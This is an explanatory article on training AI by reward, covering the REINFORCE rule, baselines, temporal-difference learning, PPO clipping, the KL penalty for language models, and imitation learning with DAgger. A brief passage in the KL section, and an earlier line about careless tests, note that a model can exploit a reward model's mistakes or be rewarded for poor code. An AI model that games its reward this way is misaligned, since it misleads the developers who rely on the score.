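# Training AI by reward: how it works, how it differs from training directed by people, and how far it resembles grading students

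## What learning from reward is, and what human-directed training is

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Nobody has to tell the program which action was right. In human-directed training, people give the program behaviour to copy or judge what it did. The two methods overlap when a person's judgement serves as the score. Researchers have used both on board games, robots and language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), and most large language models are now trained with some of each.

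### The vocabulary, in a game of noughts and crosses

A program that learns noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe in America) is an example of an *agent*. On each turn it faces a *situation*, the current board, and picks an *action*, an empty square to fill. It picks using a *policy*, a rule that gives each available action a probability in every situation. Textbooks write π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s. An untrained agent might give each of the nine squares on an empty board a probability of 1/9. After a few thousand games, it might give the centre 0.7 and the corners most of the rest.

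Donald Michie, an early British researcher in machine learning, built such an agent out of matchboxes in the early 1960s. Each possible position had its own box, which held coloured beads, one colour per move. To play, an operator found the box for the current position and drew a bead at random. The policy was the mix of beads, and anyone could read it by opening the boxes. After a game, Michie added beads to the boxes that had been used or took some out, which changed the odds for the next game.

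One game from the empty board to the finish is an *attempt*. (The literature says "episode" or, for language models, "rollout".) The *reward* is a number that scores an action or a finished attempt. For a board game the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. What counts in training is the total reward over the attempt, not the next reward alone:

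G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where T is the final step. Some tasks have no final step, and there the sum could grow without limit. Designers then shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the first counts for about a third of its face value. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total, meaning the average over the agent's own random choices and whatever the opponent does in reply.

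This set-up creates two difficulties. First, a move that earns no immediate reward can still decide the game, so the final score has to change how likely the agent is to repeat moves it made much earlier. Second, a score gives less information than a correction. A reward of −1 shows that the agent lost, but not which move lost the game or what move would have been better. An agent that learns from scores therefore has to keep trying moves it does not yet favour to find out whether any of them is better. An agent that only copies does not have to do this, because a *demonstration*, a recorded example of a person or a stronger system doing the task, gives it a good move regardless of what it would have played.

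### Who chooses the behaviour, and who scores it

Most training methods can be sorted by who chooses the behaviour that the agent learns from and who or what scores that behaviour.

| Method | Who chooses the behaviour | Who or what scores it | In noughts and crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A person | Nobody | The agent copies moves from a strong player's recorded games |
| Learning from human ratings | The agent | People | The agent plays, and people say which of two games it played better |
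| Learning from a checked result | The agent | A test | The agent plays, and the rules settle who won |

*Imitation* raises the probability of the demonstrated action without using a reward. Roboticists call it behaviour cloning, and people who train language models call it supervised fine-tuning.

Learning from human ratings is both reinforcement learning, because the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and human-directed training, because that reward depends on what people think of the output. The standard example is the systems that made chatbots popular. Rating every attempt would take people far too long, so they usually compare a sample of outputs. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their preferences and does the scoring from then on.

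The *grader* is whatever produces the reward. In learning from a checked result, the grader is the rules of a game or a piece of software. The software might check whether a program the agent wrote passes its tests, or compare a final answer with a known one. This kind of reward is usually called "verifiable reward"; *checkable reward* means the same. An agent that learns from its own scored attempts, with no human demonstrations, is a *self-taught agent*.

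People still design the training even though they no longer score each attempt, so the word "self-taught" can mislead. Somebody chose noughts and crosses as the game and decided that three in a row wins and that a draw is worth 0, not half a win. For a model that writes software, somebody picks the problems and writes the tests, and if a test is written carelessly, the model will be rewarded for poor code.

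*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, published by Arthur Samuel in 1959, described a program that scored board positions partly by how many more pieces it had than its opponent. Samuel noted that if the programmer reversed the sign of that term, the program would play "give-away" checkers and would get better at giving pieces away as it practiced. He let the program adjust many other things, but held that the experimenter must fix this sign as part of the instructions that define the task.

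### Where the idea came from

The principle comes from the study of animals. In 1911 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike stated what he called the law of effect: an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort follows. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change. The rule Michie applied to his beads is close to this law, with positive numbers in place of satisfaction and negative numbers in place of discomfort.

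Samuel's checkers player was among the first programs to use this kind of learning in a game that people find hard. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach with a weighted sum of features, and used those scores to choose a move. It learned by changing the weights. Samuel gave it the rules, a sense of direction (a preference for quick wins over slow ones) and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without their weights. After 8 to 10 hours of machine play, it could beat him. The program could play both sides of the board, which Samuel found especially useful early in learning. It could also follow published games between experts, working out its own choice at each turn and then making the book's move. But Samuel did not make the expert moves count more heavily in its learning, and he chose not to give it standard openings.

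The program beat Samuel, its author, but he was not a master, and good amateurs found it tricky but beatable. Unlike Michie's matchboxes, it had no explicit reward for winning. Its scores were therefore not firmly tied to the outcome of games, and in long runs of play against itself it sometimes got worse. Samuel then had to reset its largest weight to zero. Researchers already faced a choice between self-play and human examples in the 1960s. Samuel's 1967 version, which relied heavily on experts' games, played much better, though still below master level.

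Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who began studying reinforcement learning at the University of Massachusetts in late 1979, largely shaped the modern field. They found that many earlier researchers had talked of reward and punishment but studied systems that learned from labelled correct answers. Their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition 2018), distinguishes the two kinds of learning. It describes a reinforcement learner as one that is not told which actions to take and must try them to discover which bring the most reward.

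Besides the policy and the reward, the textbook describes a value function, which estimates the total reward to expect from a given situation onward, and, in some systems, a model of the environment for planning ahead. It also proposes the "reward hypothesis" that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Sutton and Barto say this hypothesis has worked well in practice but do not claim it has been proven, and even if it is right, someone still has to find a number that represents the intended goal.

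### How language models go through it

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies the older vocabulary by treating the prompt as the situation and the complete reply as the action, so one prompt with one reply makes a whole attempt. The reward usually covers the entire reply, without discounting (γ = 1). In this basic scheme a reply does not determine the next prompt, unlike a move in noughts and crosses, which changes the board for the next move. The long chain of situations and actions returns in tasks where the model runs a command, reads the output and decides what to run next.

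The bigger difference is that Michie's matchboxes began with no skill, while a language model begins reward training as a *base model*, which has already learned to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. Some models have also been trained by imitation first. So even a language model that counts as self-taught in its reward training has already learned a great deal from human writing.

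The usual order of training is text prediction (called "pre-training"), then imitation, then reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard around the time of ChatGPT, followed this order on a scale that now looks tiny. By Lambert's account, the imitation stage used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. OpenAI then built a reward model with 33,000 prompts and ran the reward stage on 31,000.

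Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for imitation, most of them written by other language models. The behaviour to be imitated may therefore be chosen by a stronger model instead of a person. Tülu 3 then used about a million preference pairs and finished with a small round of training with checkable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts, mainly to improve skills such as mathematics.

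The order is a habit more than a law. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in work it released in January 2025, first applied reward training directly to a base model, with no imitation stage, and called the result R1-Zero. It then built its main model, DeepSeek-R1, in four steps:

1. imitation of more than 100,000 worked solutions, which DeepSeek sampled from R1-Zero and filtered heavily;
2. a long run of reward training on reasoning problems;
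3. imitation again, on about 800,000 examples, which DeepSeek assembled largely by keeping the good answers from the model it had just trained;
4. a last round that mixed checkable rewards with reward models.

Much of what DeepSeek-R1 imitated therefore came from earlier reward training. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models, each with its own imitation and reward stages, and then training a single final model to match them all. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

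Simpler training recipes follow the same basic sequence. The chip maker NVIDIA lists pre-training, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B*, one of its smaller 2026 models. The reinforcement learning stage covered mathematics, code, science, instruction following, long conversations and tool use over several steps.

### How much computing time the reward stage takes

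For years the reward stage was a small final step in training. As late as June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described laboratories' spending on it as generally small compared with their spending on text prediction. That has changed quickly. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December, Lambert (2026) compared the two stages for three models whose developers had published enough information to calculate the GPU-hours used in each. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

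| Model | Text prediction (GPU-hours) | Reward training (GPU-hours) | Reward training relative to text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

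The Beam figure is a minimum, because its developer, Reflection AI, said only that text prediction took "under" four weeks. The figure for Inkling 2 Small is less certain, because its developer, Thinking Machines, gave the length of the text-prediction run but not the number of chips, which Lambert supplied himself. The sample is also only three models, none of them from the largest closed laboratories. For two of those laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate of how their combined computing is divided. In that estimate, text prediction falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while reward training and the other stages after text prediction rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, and the 55% includes imitation. Still, both sets of figures point the same way by a wide margin.

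Most of the time in training by reward goes to producing attempts, because the model has to make many of them before the training can adjust anything. SemiAnalysis explains that in the method DeepSeek used for R1, the model writes several separate answers to each question, and each answer is an attempt. Reflection's run for Beam generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks on 10,500 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors, according to Marshall (2026) in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. That is about four GPU-minutes per attempt at most, including the adjustments to the model.

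Generating text also uses a processor less efficiently than training on text does, because each token can be computed only after the one before it. An hour of reward training therefore tends to involve less arithmetic than an hour of text prediction, and Lambert warns that the reward stage accounts for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the GPU-hours. Beam's ratio of 1.7 compares chip time, so the ratio of calculations would be lower.

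## How a reward changes what an agent does

Producing attempts uses most of the computing time in reward training, but the agent changes only afterwards, when the training software turns scores into adjustments. The loop is short:

1. The agent acts, drawing each action at random according to its policy.
2. The grader scores the attempt.
3. The software compares the score with the score to be expected from that situation.
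4. If the score beat the expectation, the software makes the actions in the attempt more likely. If it fell short, the software makes them less likely.
5. The agent tries again with the changed policy.

Michie did the fourth step by hand, with his beads, and each of his boxes covered a single position. A neural network's policy depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, each of which affects what the agent does in many situations. To make one action more likely, the software has to calculate which parameters to raise or lower, and by how much.

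### The update rule

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a rule for this and named it REINFORCE. In today's notation, the change after one action is

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇θ log π(a | s)

- θ stands for the parameters, and Δθ for the change to them.
- α is the learning rate, a positive number that sets the size of the step.
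- r is the reward. Where an attempt has many steps, the total G takes its place.
- b is the *baseline*, the reward to expect. The difference r − b is the *advantage*: how much better the attempt scored than expected.
- π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took.
- ∇θ log π(a | s) is a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives how fast the logarithm of that probability would rise if the parameter rose a little. Moving the parameters along this list makes the action more likely.

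Training moves the agent's parameters along the gradient when the advantage is positive and against it when the advantage is negative, and the step grows with the size of the advantage. Methods built on this rule are called policy-gradient methods, and they include those most widely used to train language models by reward.

The logarithm looks odd at first, but it comes from a short calculation. The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all actions of π(a)·r(a). Its gradient is the sum of ∇π(a)·r(a). An agent cannot try every action to compute that sum, but ∇π(a) equals π(a)·∇log π(a), so the sum can be rewritten as

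Σ π(a) · r(a) · ∇log π(a)

This is an average over actions drawn from the agent's own policy. One try gives a noisy but unbiased estimate, and averaging many tries gives a good one. The logarithm also corrects for how often the agent tries each action, because it makes each try of a common action change the parameters less.

The same trick works for an attempt with many steps. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the opponent's replies. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the opponent's terms have zero gradient because they do not depend on θ. The agent can therefore learn without a model of how the opponent, or a computer it is operating, will respond.

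Williams proved that the average update never points away from higher expected reward, but not that the agent ends up with the best policy. He listed the lack of a general convergence theory as one of the method's main weaknesses.

### One update by hand

Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B. Behind the probabilities lie two scores, h_A and h_B, both 0 at the start. The policy converts scores to probabilities with the softmax formula:

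π(A) = e^(h_A) / (e^(h_A) + e^(h_B))

With equal scores, each action has a probability of 50%. A language model computes probabilities the same way, with one score for every token in its vocabulary. In the gradient for this formula, the entry for the chosen action's score is 1 minus that action's probability, and the entry for the other score is the negative of the other action's probability. If the agent tries A, the entries are +0.5 for A's score and −0.5 for the other score.

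Suppose A earns a reward of 1 when the expected reward was 0.5, so the advantage is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, h_A rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and h_B falls by 0.25. The scores are now 0.5 apart, and the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%.

Training on a demonstration of action A uses the same rule, with a weight of 1 in place of the advantage. It involves no reward or expected reward, and the software raises the log-probability of A.

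| What happened | Weight | Change in h_A | Change in h_B | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tried A and earned 1 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 62% |
| The agent tried A and earned 0.5, as expected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| The agent tried A and earned 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 38% |
| A person demonstrated A | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 73% |

The exact percentages depend on the set-up. In Williams's two-action example, a single score favours one action over the other, and the same success would raise the probability of A to only 56%.

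Learning from reward therefore resembles imitating one's own attempts, each weighted by how well it went. In Lambert's sample program, for example, training minimises the negative of a reply's log-probability times its advantage. Setting every advantage to 1 turns this into the formula for imitation.

A demonstration's weight stays the same over time, though, while a success's weight shrinks as the agent comes to expect success. A second demonstration of A again has a weight of 1 and lifts A from 73% to 82%. If A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0, an agent that picks A 62% of the time should expect a reward of 0.62, so a second success has an advantage of only 0.38 and lifts A from 62% to 69%.

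A bad score can single out one action as a mistake by giving it a negative weight, which plain imitation cannot do. A demonstration of action A lowers the probability of all other actions, good and bad alike. Some training recipes don't use negative weights. When DeepSeek had R1 imitate only a model's good answers, it in effect gave each good answer a weight of 1 and each discarded answer a weight of 0, so the discarded answers had no effect on the parameters.

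A reward below expectation makes an action less likely, but it doesn't show which other action would be better. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose any of three actions, tries the first, and scores 0.5 below expectation. The probability of the first action falls to 23%, and the other two rise to 38% each, although one of them may be far worse than the first.

### Why training subtracts an expectation

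The baseline matters a great deal in practice, even though the rule changes the agent's probabilities in the right direction on average without it. Suppose every reward in the two-action task rises by 100, so that the reward is 101 for A and 100 for B. A is still better by exactly 1. With no baseline, the first action the agent tries receives a weight of 100 or more, and one update raises its probability from 50% to almost 100%, even if the action was B. With a baseline of 100.5, trying A gives an advantage of 0.5 and raises A's probability to 62%, as before.

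Subtracting a baseline b does not bias the learning, as long as b does not depend on the action the agent has just taken. When the agent picks each action half the time, the baseline raises h_A by an amount proportional to b in half the tries and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, so its average effect is zero. Subtracting it does make individual updates vary less around their average. According to Lambert, updates vary more where rewards are rare, because most scores are then 0 or 1.

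The software can estimate the expected reward, or baseline, in several ways. It can keep a running average of recent rewards, a method Williams described and credited to Richard Sutton's 1984 thesis. A second neural network can learn to predict the reward from the situation. Group-relative scoring, which is popular for language models, compares an answer with other answers to the same prompt. Williams found no mathematical grounds for preferring one baseline to another, but his experiments and other people's convinced him that an adaptive baseline could greatly speed up learning.

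### Which action earned the reward

The two-action agent gets its score right after it chooses, but a language model may write thousands of tokens before anything checks its answer. Deciding how much each action contributed to a late reward is called the *credit assignment* problem.

REINFORCE has a blunt solution, which is to give every action in the attempt the same weight:

Δθ = α (r − b) Σ ∇θ log π(a_t | s_t)

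where the sum runs over all steps t. If the agent plays three sound moves and then a blunder, all four become less likely. This works in the long run because sound moves turn up more often in games that the agent wins than in games that it loses, so over thousands of games the undeserved blame cancels out. But it needs those thousands of games. Williams found the version for long attempts "especially slow", and put this down to its spreading credit or blame uniformly over everything the agent had done.

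Many current methods for training language models assign credit just as coarsely. Lambert notes that methods without a learned value function assign the same advantage to every token of a reply, so a correct calculation and a pointless detour get equal credit if the final answer is right. Training this way can still work on fairly long tasks. In *TMax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work by typing commands into a computer terminal, and scored only the outcome. Their model with 9 billion parameters reached 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of such agents, ahead of much larger models from earlier work.

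An action cannot affect rewards that arrived before it, so the software can weight each action by only the rewards that followed it. This improves training without any drawback when rewards arrive along the way, but it changes nothing when there is a single reward at the end.

*Temporal-difference learning*, which Williams credited to Sutton in 1988, goes further. It trains a value function, V(s), to estimate the reward still to come. After each step the software moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next situation:

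V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between V's prediction for s and the revised estimate one step later. The software does not have to wait for the attempt to end, because it uses its estimate for s′ in place of the rewards still to come.

For example, an agent walks through a three-step corridor from step 1 to step 3, and then receives a reward of 1 for leaving. All estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

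| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After pass 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first pass, only step 3's estimate changes, because the reward arrives only there. It rises halfway from 0 to 1, to 0.5. On the second pass, the agent goes from step 2 to step 3, whose estimate is now 0.5, so step 2's estimate rises halfway to that, to 0.25. Step 3's estimate then rises halfway from 0.5 to 1, to 0.75. On the third pass, step 1's estimate rises halfway to 0.25, to 0.125. The reward's effect reaches one step further back on each pass, and with more passes all three estimates approach 1.

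Waiting for the final reward before updating the estimates would have been faster here. If the software had moved every estimate halfway to that reward after each pass, all three would be 0.875 after three passes. Temporal-difference learning becomes more useful when attempts are long, when luck affects the result, or when different routes lead through the same place. If the agent finds a side door that opens onto step 3, the software can immediately estimate the value of the place behind the door from step 3's estimate, which already reflects three earlier passes.

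The software can also use the temporal-difference error to update the policy right after each action. Suppose the agent is at step 2, where the estimate is 0.5, and can now move back as well as forward. A step forward leads to an estimate of 0.875, for an error of +0.375, and a step back leads to an estimate of 0.125, for an error of −0.375. Neither action earned a reward, but the software can treat these errors as estimates of each action's advantage and make stepping forward more likely and stepping back less likely.

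These verdicts are only as good as the value estimates behind them, which are poor early in training. A common compromise adds up the errors of the current step and the later ones, shrinking each later one by a further factor of γλ:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

where δ_t is the temporal-difference error at step t and λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 the software trusts the next estimate completely. With λ = 1 the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the rewards that actually arrived minus the starting estimate. The name for this is generalized advantage estimation.

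For a language model, the value function is usually another large network, often a copy of the model itself. It takes up memory, and Lambert says that researchers have no established best practice for training it from a language model. Largely for these reasons, many recipes went back to using one weight for the whole reply. In board games, a program can also search ahead from a position and train its policy on the moves the search selects, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

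### Trying actions that look worse

An agent that learns from scores finds out only about the actions it tries. Suppose action A earns a reward of 1, action B earns 0.6, and the software uses no baseline. The agent starts with a 50% chance of choosing each and happens to try B. Because the reward is positive, the probability of choosing B rises to 65%. The agent is now more likely to try B again, and a second try raises the probability to 74%. There is about a 16% chance that the agent's first five tries are all B, which brings the probability to 86%. In that case, the agent has settled on the worse action because it was the first to earn a reward.

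The agent can still recover. Trying A once now would bring the probability of B back to about 52%, because an unlikely action gets a large push when it is rewarded. But each further round with B makes the agent less likely to try A. Williams compared the process to a random walk between two barriers, which drifts towards the better side but can still end at the wrong one. In the simplest version of his rule, with rewards of 0 or 1 and no baseline, the agent always ends up choosing the same action every time, and there is always some chance that it is the inferior one. He conjectured that this chance is typically "comfortably small".

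A baseline helps if it is set at the right level. With b = 0.8, halfway between the two rewards, B's reward of 0.6 is below the baseline, so the first try of B lowers B's probability to 45%. Williams noted that any baseline between the two rewards moves the policy towards the better action on every try. But the software has to estimate the baseline from the agent's own experience. If the agent has tried almost nothing but B, the estimate settles near 0.6. B's reward then matches the baseline, the advantage is zero, and the policy stops changing, even though A's reward is 0.4 higher.

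*Exploration* means trying actions that do not currently look best. It reduces reward in the short run, because most of those actions are worse. In the simplest method, the agent picks a completely random action a small fraction of the time, such as one time in ten. Policy-gradient methods already choose at random, and the difficulty is to keep them from strongly favoring one action too early. A common remedy is to add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a policy is. A 50–50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit, a 95–5 choice has about 0.29 bits, and a certain choice has zero. Williams mentioned experiments in which adding an entropy term to the reward helped some networks do especially well.

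For continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, the policy can be a bell curve, and training can adjust its centre and width separately. Under Williams's rule, a good result widens the curve if the action was far from the centre and narrows it if the action was close. If there is no baseline and rewards are never negative, the width can shrink to zero before the centre reaches even a local maximum of expected reward.

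Maximising reward itself reduces variety. If one output scores higher than all the rest, the policy with the highest expected reward produces that output every time. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, expresses this in a formula where raising expected reward is the same as lowering the sum of two terms, one of which is the policy's entropy. An image generator trained on reward alone therefore tends to stop producing images that would have scored nearly as well.

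Random choice does not help when a problem is so hard that every attempt fails. Every score is then 0 and so is the expectation, so the advantages are all zero and the parameters do not change, however varied the attempts were. Reward training can start only if the base model sometimes reaches a correct answer by chance, as one trained on a great deal of mathematics will.

### Keeping each update small

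The rule's derivation averages over actions drawn from the current policy, so the rule strictly applies to each attempt only once. After one update, the stored attempts come from an older policy. Reusing them would reduce the work of collecting new ones, which is considerable, but it can distort the policy. In the two-action task, applying the plain rule ten times to the same single success raises the probability of A from 50% to 91%, even though the agent has tried A only once.

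Schulman, Wolski and colleagues reported in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) that reuse of this kind often led to "destructively large policy updates". A large bad update does more damage here than in imitation, where the examples are fixed, because a reward-trained agent makes its own training data. If one update makes the agent worse, its next attempts are worse too, and it may stop producing the ones it would need to recover.

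Their method, PPO, tracks how far each action's probability has moved. The ratio

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

starts at 1 for each fresh batch of attempts. PPO then maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where A is now the advantage, ε is a small number such as 0.2, and "clip" means that any ratio outside the range counts as the nearest end of it. If an action had a probability of 50% and a positive advantage, PPO stops pushing once it has passed 60%. If the advantage was negative, PPO stops once the probability has dropped below 40%. Beyond those points the formula is flat, so the gradient is zero.

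The "min" makes the limit one-sided. If an action did well but its probability has fallen below 40%, perhaps because an update for another situation lowered it, PPO still applies the full correction. Clipping removes the incentive to push a probability further once it has moved far enough, but it doesn't stop the probability from passing the limit. The first step on a batch is never clipped, because the ratio is then exactly 1. In the worked example, that step alone raises A to 62%, slightly past the limit, and after it the same success would push A no further.

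Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Penalty for moving away from the previous policy, best setting | 0.74 |

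Training without a limit did worse on average than not training at all. The average was negative because of one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, so it overstates how badly the other six went. Clipping also did only modestly better than the penalty. Part of the case for clipping was its simplicity. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that clipping approximates the hard limit that an earlier method imposed through much heavier computation.

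Later work found a similar collapse in the group-based method that DeepSeek used for R1. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes experiments on small models trained from scratch, with reward only at the end of each attempt. When the researchers removed a penalty for moving away from the policy that had produced the attempts, errors rose during training instead of falling.

Clipping lets rare actions gain little probability. A token at 50% can climb to 60% before clipping stops the increase, but a token at 1% can climb only to 1.2%. Lambert points out that the update may therefore leave out an unusual token that opens a key step of reasoning, just when the model most needs to learn it. The ratio is also unstable for unlikely tokens, since a tiny absolute change can double it. Several teams replaced it in 2026. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes one method that estimates how far the two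 policies have diverged at each token and leaves out the tokens where they differ too much.

### Holding a language model near its starting point

PPO limits how much each update changes a model, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. This is a particular worry for language models, because almost everything useful about them comes from earlier training. The reward measures one thing, such as the score a reward model gives the answer, and doesn't cover grammar or staying in one language unless the grader checks for them. Lambert lists what models produce when the optimisation goes wrong: repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches wildly wrong answers.

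The usual safeguard keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reward training, the reference model, and charges the new model for departing from it:

reward = score − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To estimate it, the software takes a reply written by the new model and subtracts the reference model's log-probability for that reply from the new model's. If the two models agree, the difference averages zero. If the new model is likely to write text that the reference model would almost never write, the difference is large. The number β sets how heavily the difference is penalised.

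Small differences in token probability add up over a long reply. If the new model assigns each of 500 tokens a probability 5% higher than the reference model does, the log-probabilities differ by about 24 in total. At β = 0.05, the penalty is about 1.2, which is more than a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

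where x is the prompt, y is the reply, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Training keeps the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards replies with high rewards. Say the reference model gives a good reply 10% of the time and a poor one 90% of the time, and the rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the ideal policy gives the good reply 23% of the time. With β = 0.5 the figure is 45%, and with β = 0.1 it is above 99.9%. A reply to which the reference model gives no chance at all stays at zero for any β.

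The formula also makes the comparison with imitation more precise. Lambert shows that imitation minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model, while reward training with this penalty minimises the divergence from the model to the tilted policy π*. The order matters because imitation heavily penalises the model wherever the demonstrations contain something it would hardly ever produce, so the model has to cover all of them. Reward training penalises the model only for what it does produce, so the model can do well by concentrating on a few kinds of good reply.

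β is hard to choose because a value that is too high stops the model from learning and one that is too low lets it drift. The first researchers to train language models on human preferences set a target for the divergence, and their software raised or lowered β by up to 2% at each update to keep the divergence near that target. Researchers later moved to a small constant, such as 0.05.

By 2026 many developers had dropped the penalty. Lambert still describes it as standard when a reward model does the scoring, because a policy can drift towards the reward model's mistakes and exploit them. A checkable reward is harder to fool, and with this kind of reward the penalty mostly slows learning. The developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference model. Lambert also shows a run without the penalty in which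 an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters improved steadily over about a million attempts. Its divergence from the starting point rose for a while, then levelled off and fluctuated.

Ivison, Lambert and colleagues found that keeping a small penalty made collapses less severe for their terminal agents but also lowered the reward, and they left it out of the final recipe. Their main problem was a different kind of drift. In long tasks, training can move the model away from the version that is still producing the attempts, and the program that generates text and the one that trains on it can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. They saw no instability in attempts shorter than five turns, but it increased once attempts went past ten.

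## Choosing between examples, human ratings and checked results

The update rule works whether its weight comes from a demonstration, a person's rating or a program's check. The designer's choice between them depends mostly on whether someone can demonstrate the task, whether someone can judge a result by looking at it, and whether a program can check it.

Most people can fold a shirt in front of a camera, but few could write a program that recognises a well-folded one. A reader can often say which of two summaries is better without being able to write either. A program can quickly confirm that a route through a maze reaches the exit, even if nobody has ever taken it. Many tasks allow more than one of these signals (examples, ratings or automatic checks), and the choice then depends on how much effort each one takes and how it can fail.

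### Demonstrations, and how a copier drifts

An agent can learn from demonstrations without a grader and without trying anything dangerous. Producing the demonstrations takes a skilled person's time or, for many language models, the money to run a stronger model.

Imitation trains an agent to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour rather than to achieve the result, so the agent can copy the wrong part of that behaviour. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* cites earlier work in which models trained on a stronger model's answers picked up its style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

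The best-known failure of learning from demonstrations, called *compounding error*, comes from situations the demonstrations leave out. Suppose an agent learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, who keeps to the middle of the lane in nearly every example. If the agent steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the edge, it has few examples from there, so its next action is closer to a guess, and a bad guess takes it somewhere even less familiar.

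Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Say the copier picks a wrong action at an average rate of ε in the situations the expert meets, and each step of the task can cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the copier's cost exceeds the expert's by at most

T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, that is 100² × 0.001 = 10. If every error cost only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be Tε, or 0.1. The same average error rate can produce either figure, depending on when the errors happen and whether the copier recovers:

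| Where the errors fall | What follows an error | Expected extra cost over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, 0.1% on each step | The agent is back on course at the next step | 0.1 |
| Evenly, 0.1% on each step | Every later step is wrong too | about 4.9 |
| All on the first step, with a 10% chance | Every later step is wrong too | 10 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the figure in the first row but can quadruple the one in the last.

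### Asking the expert about the agent's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and the agent trains on the recording.
2. The agent performs the task itself.
3. The expert gives the right action for each situation that the agent reached.
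4. The software adds these answers to the earlier examples and trains the agent on all of them. Then the process returns to step 2.

With DAgger, the agent makes mistakes during training and the expert shows it how to recover. The bound on the extra cost becomes roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs five steps to recover, u is about 5 and the extra cost in the example is about 0.5. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as 100, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain copying.

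One of the experiments used a kart-racing game on a floating track, where a bad turn could send the kart over the edge. A person supplied the steering examples. Plain copying did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the agent trained on one lap per round and had stopped falling off by the fifteenth round. In a second experiment, on Super Mario Bros., the agent trained by plain copying often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings never showed what to do when standing next to one.

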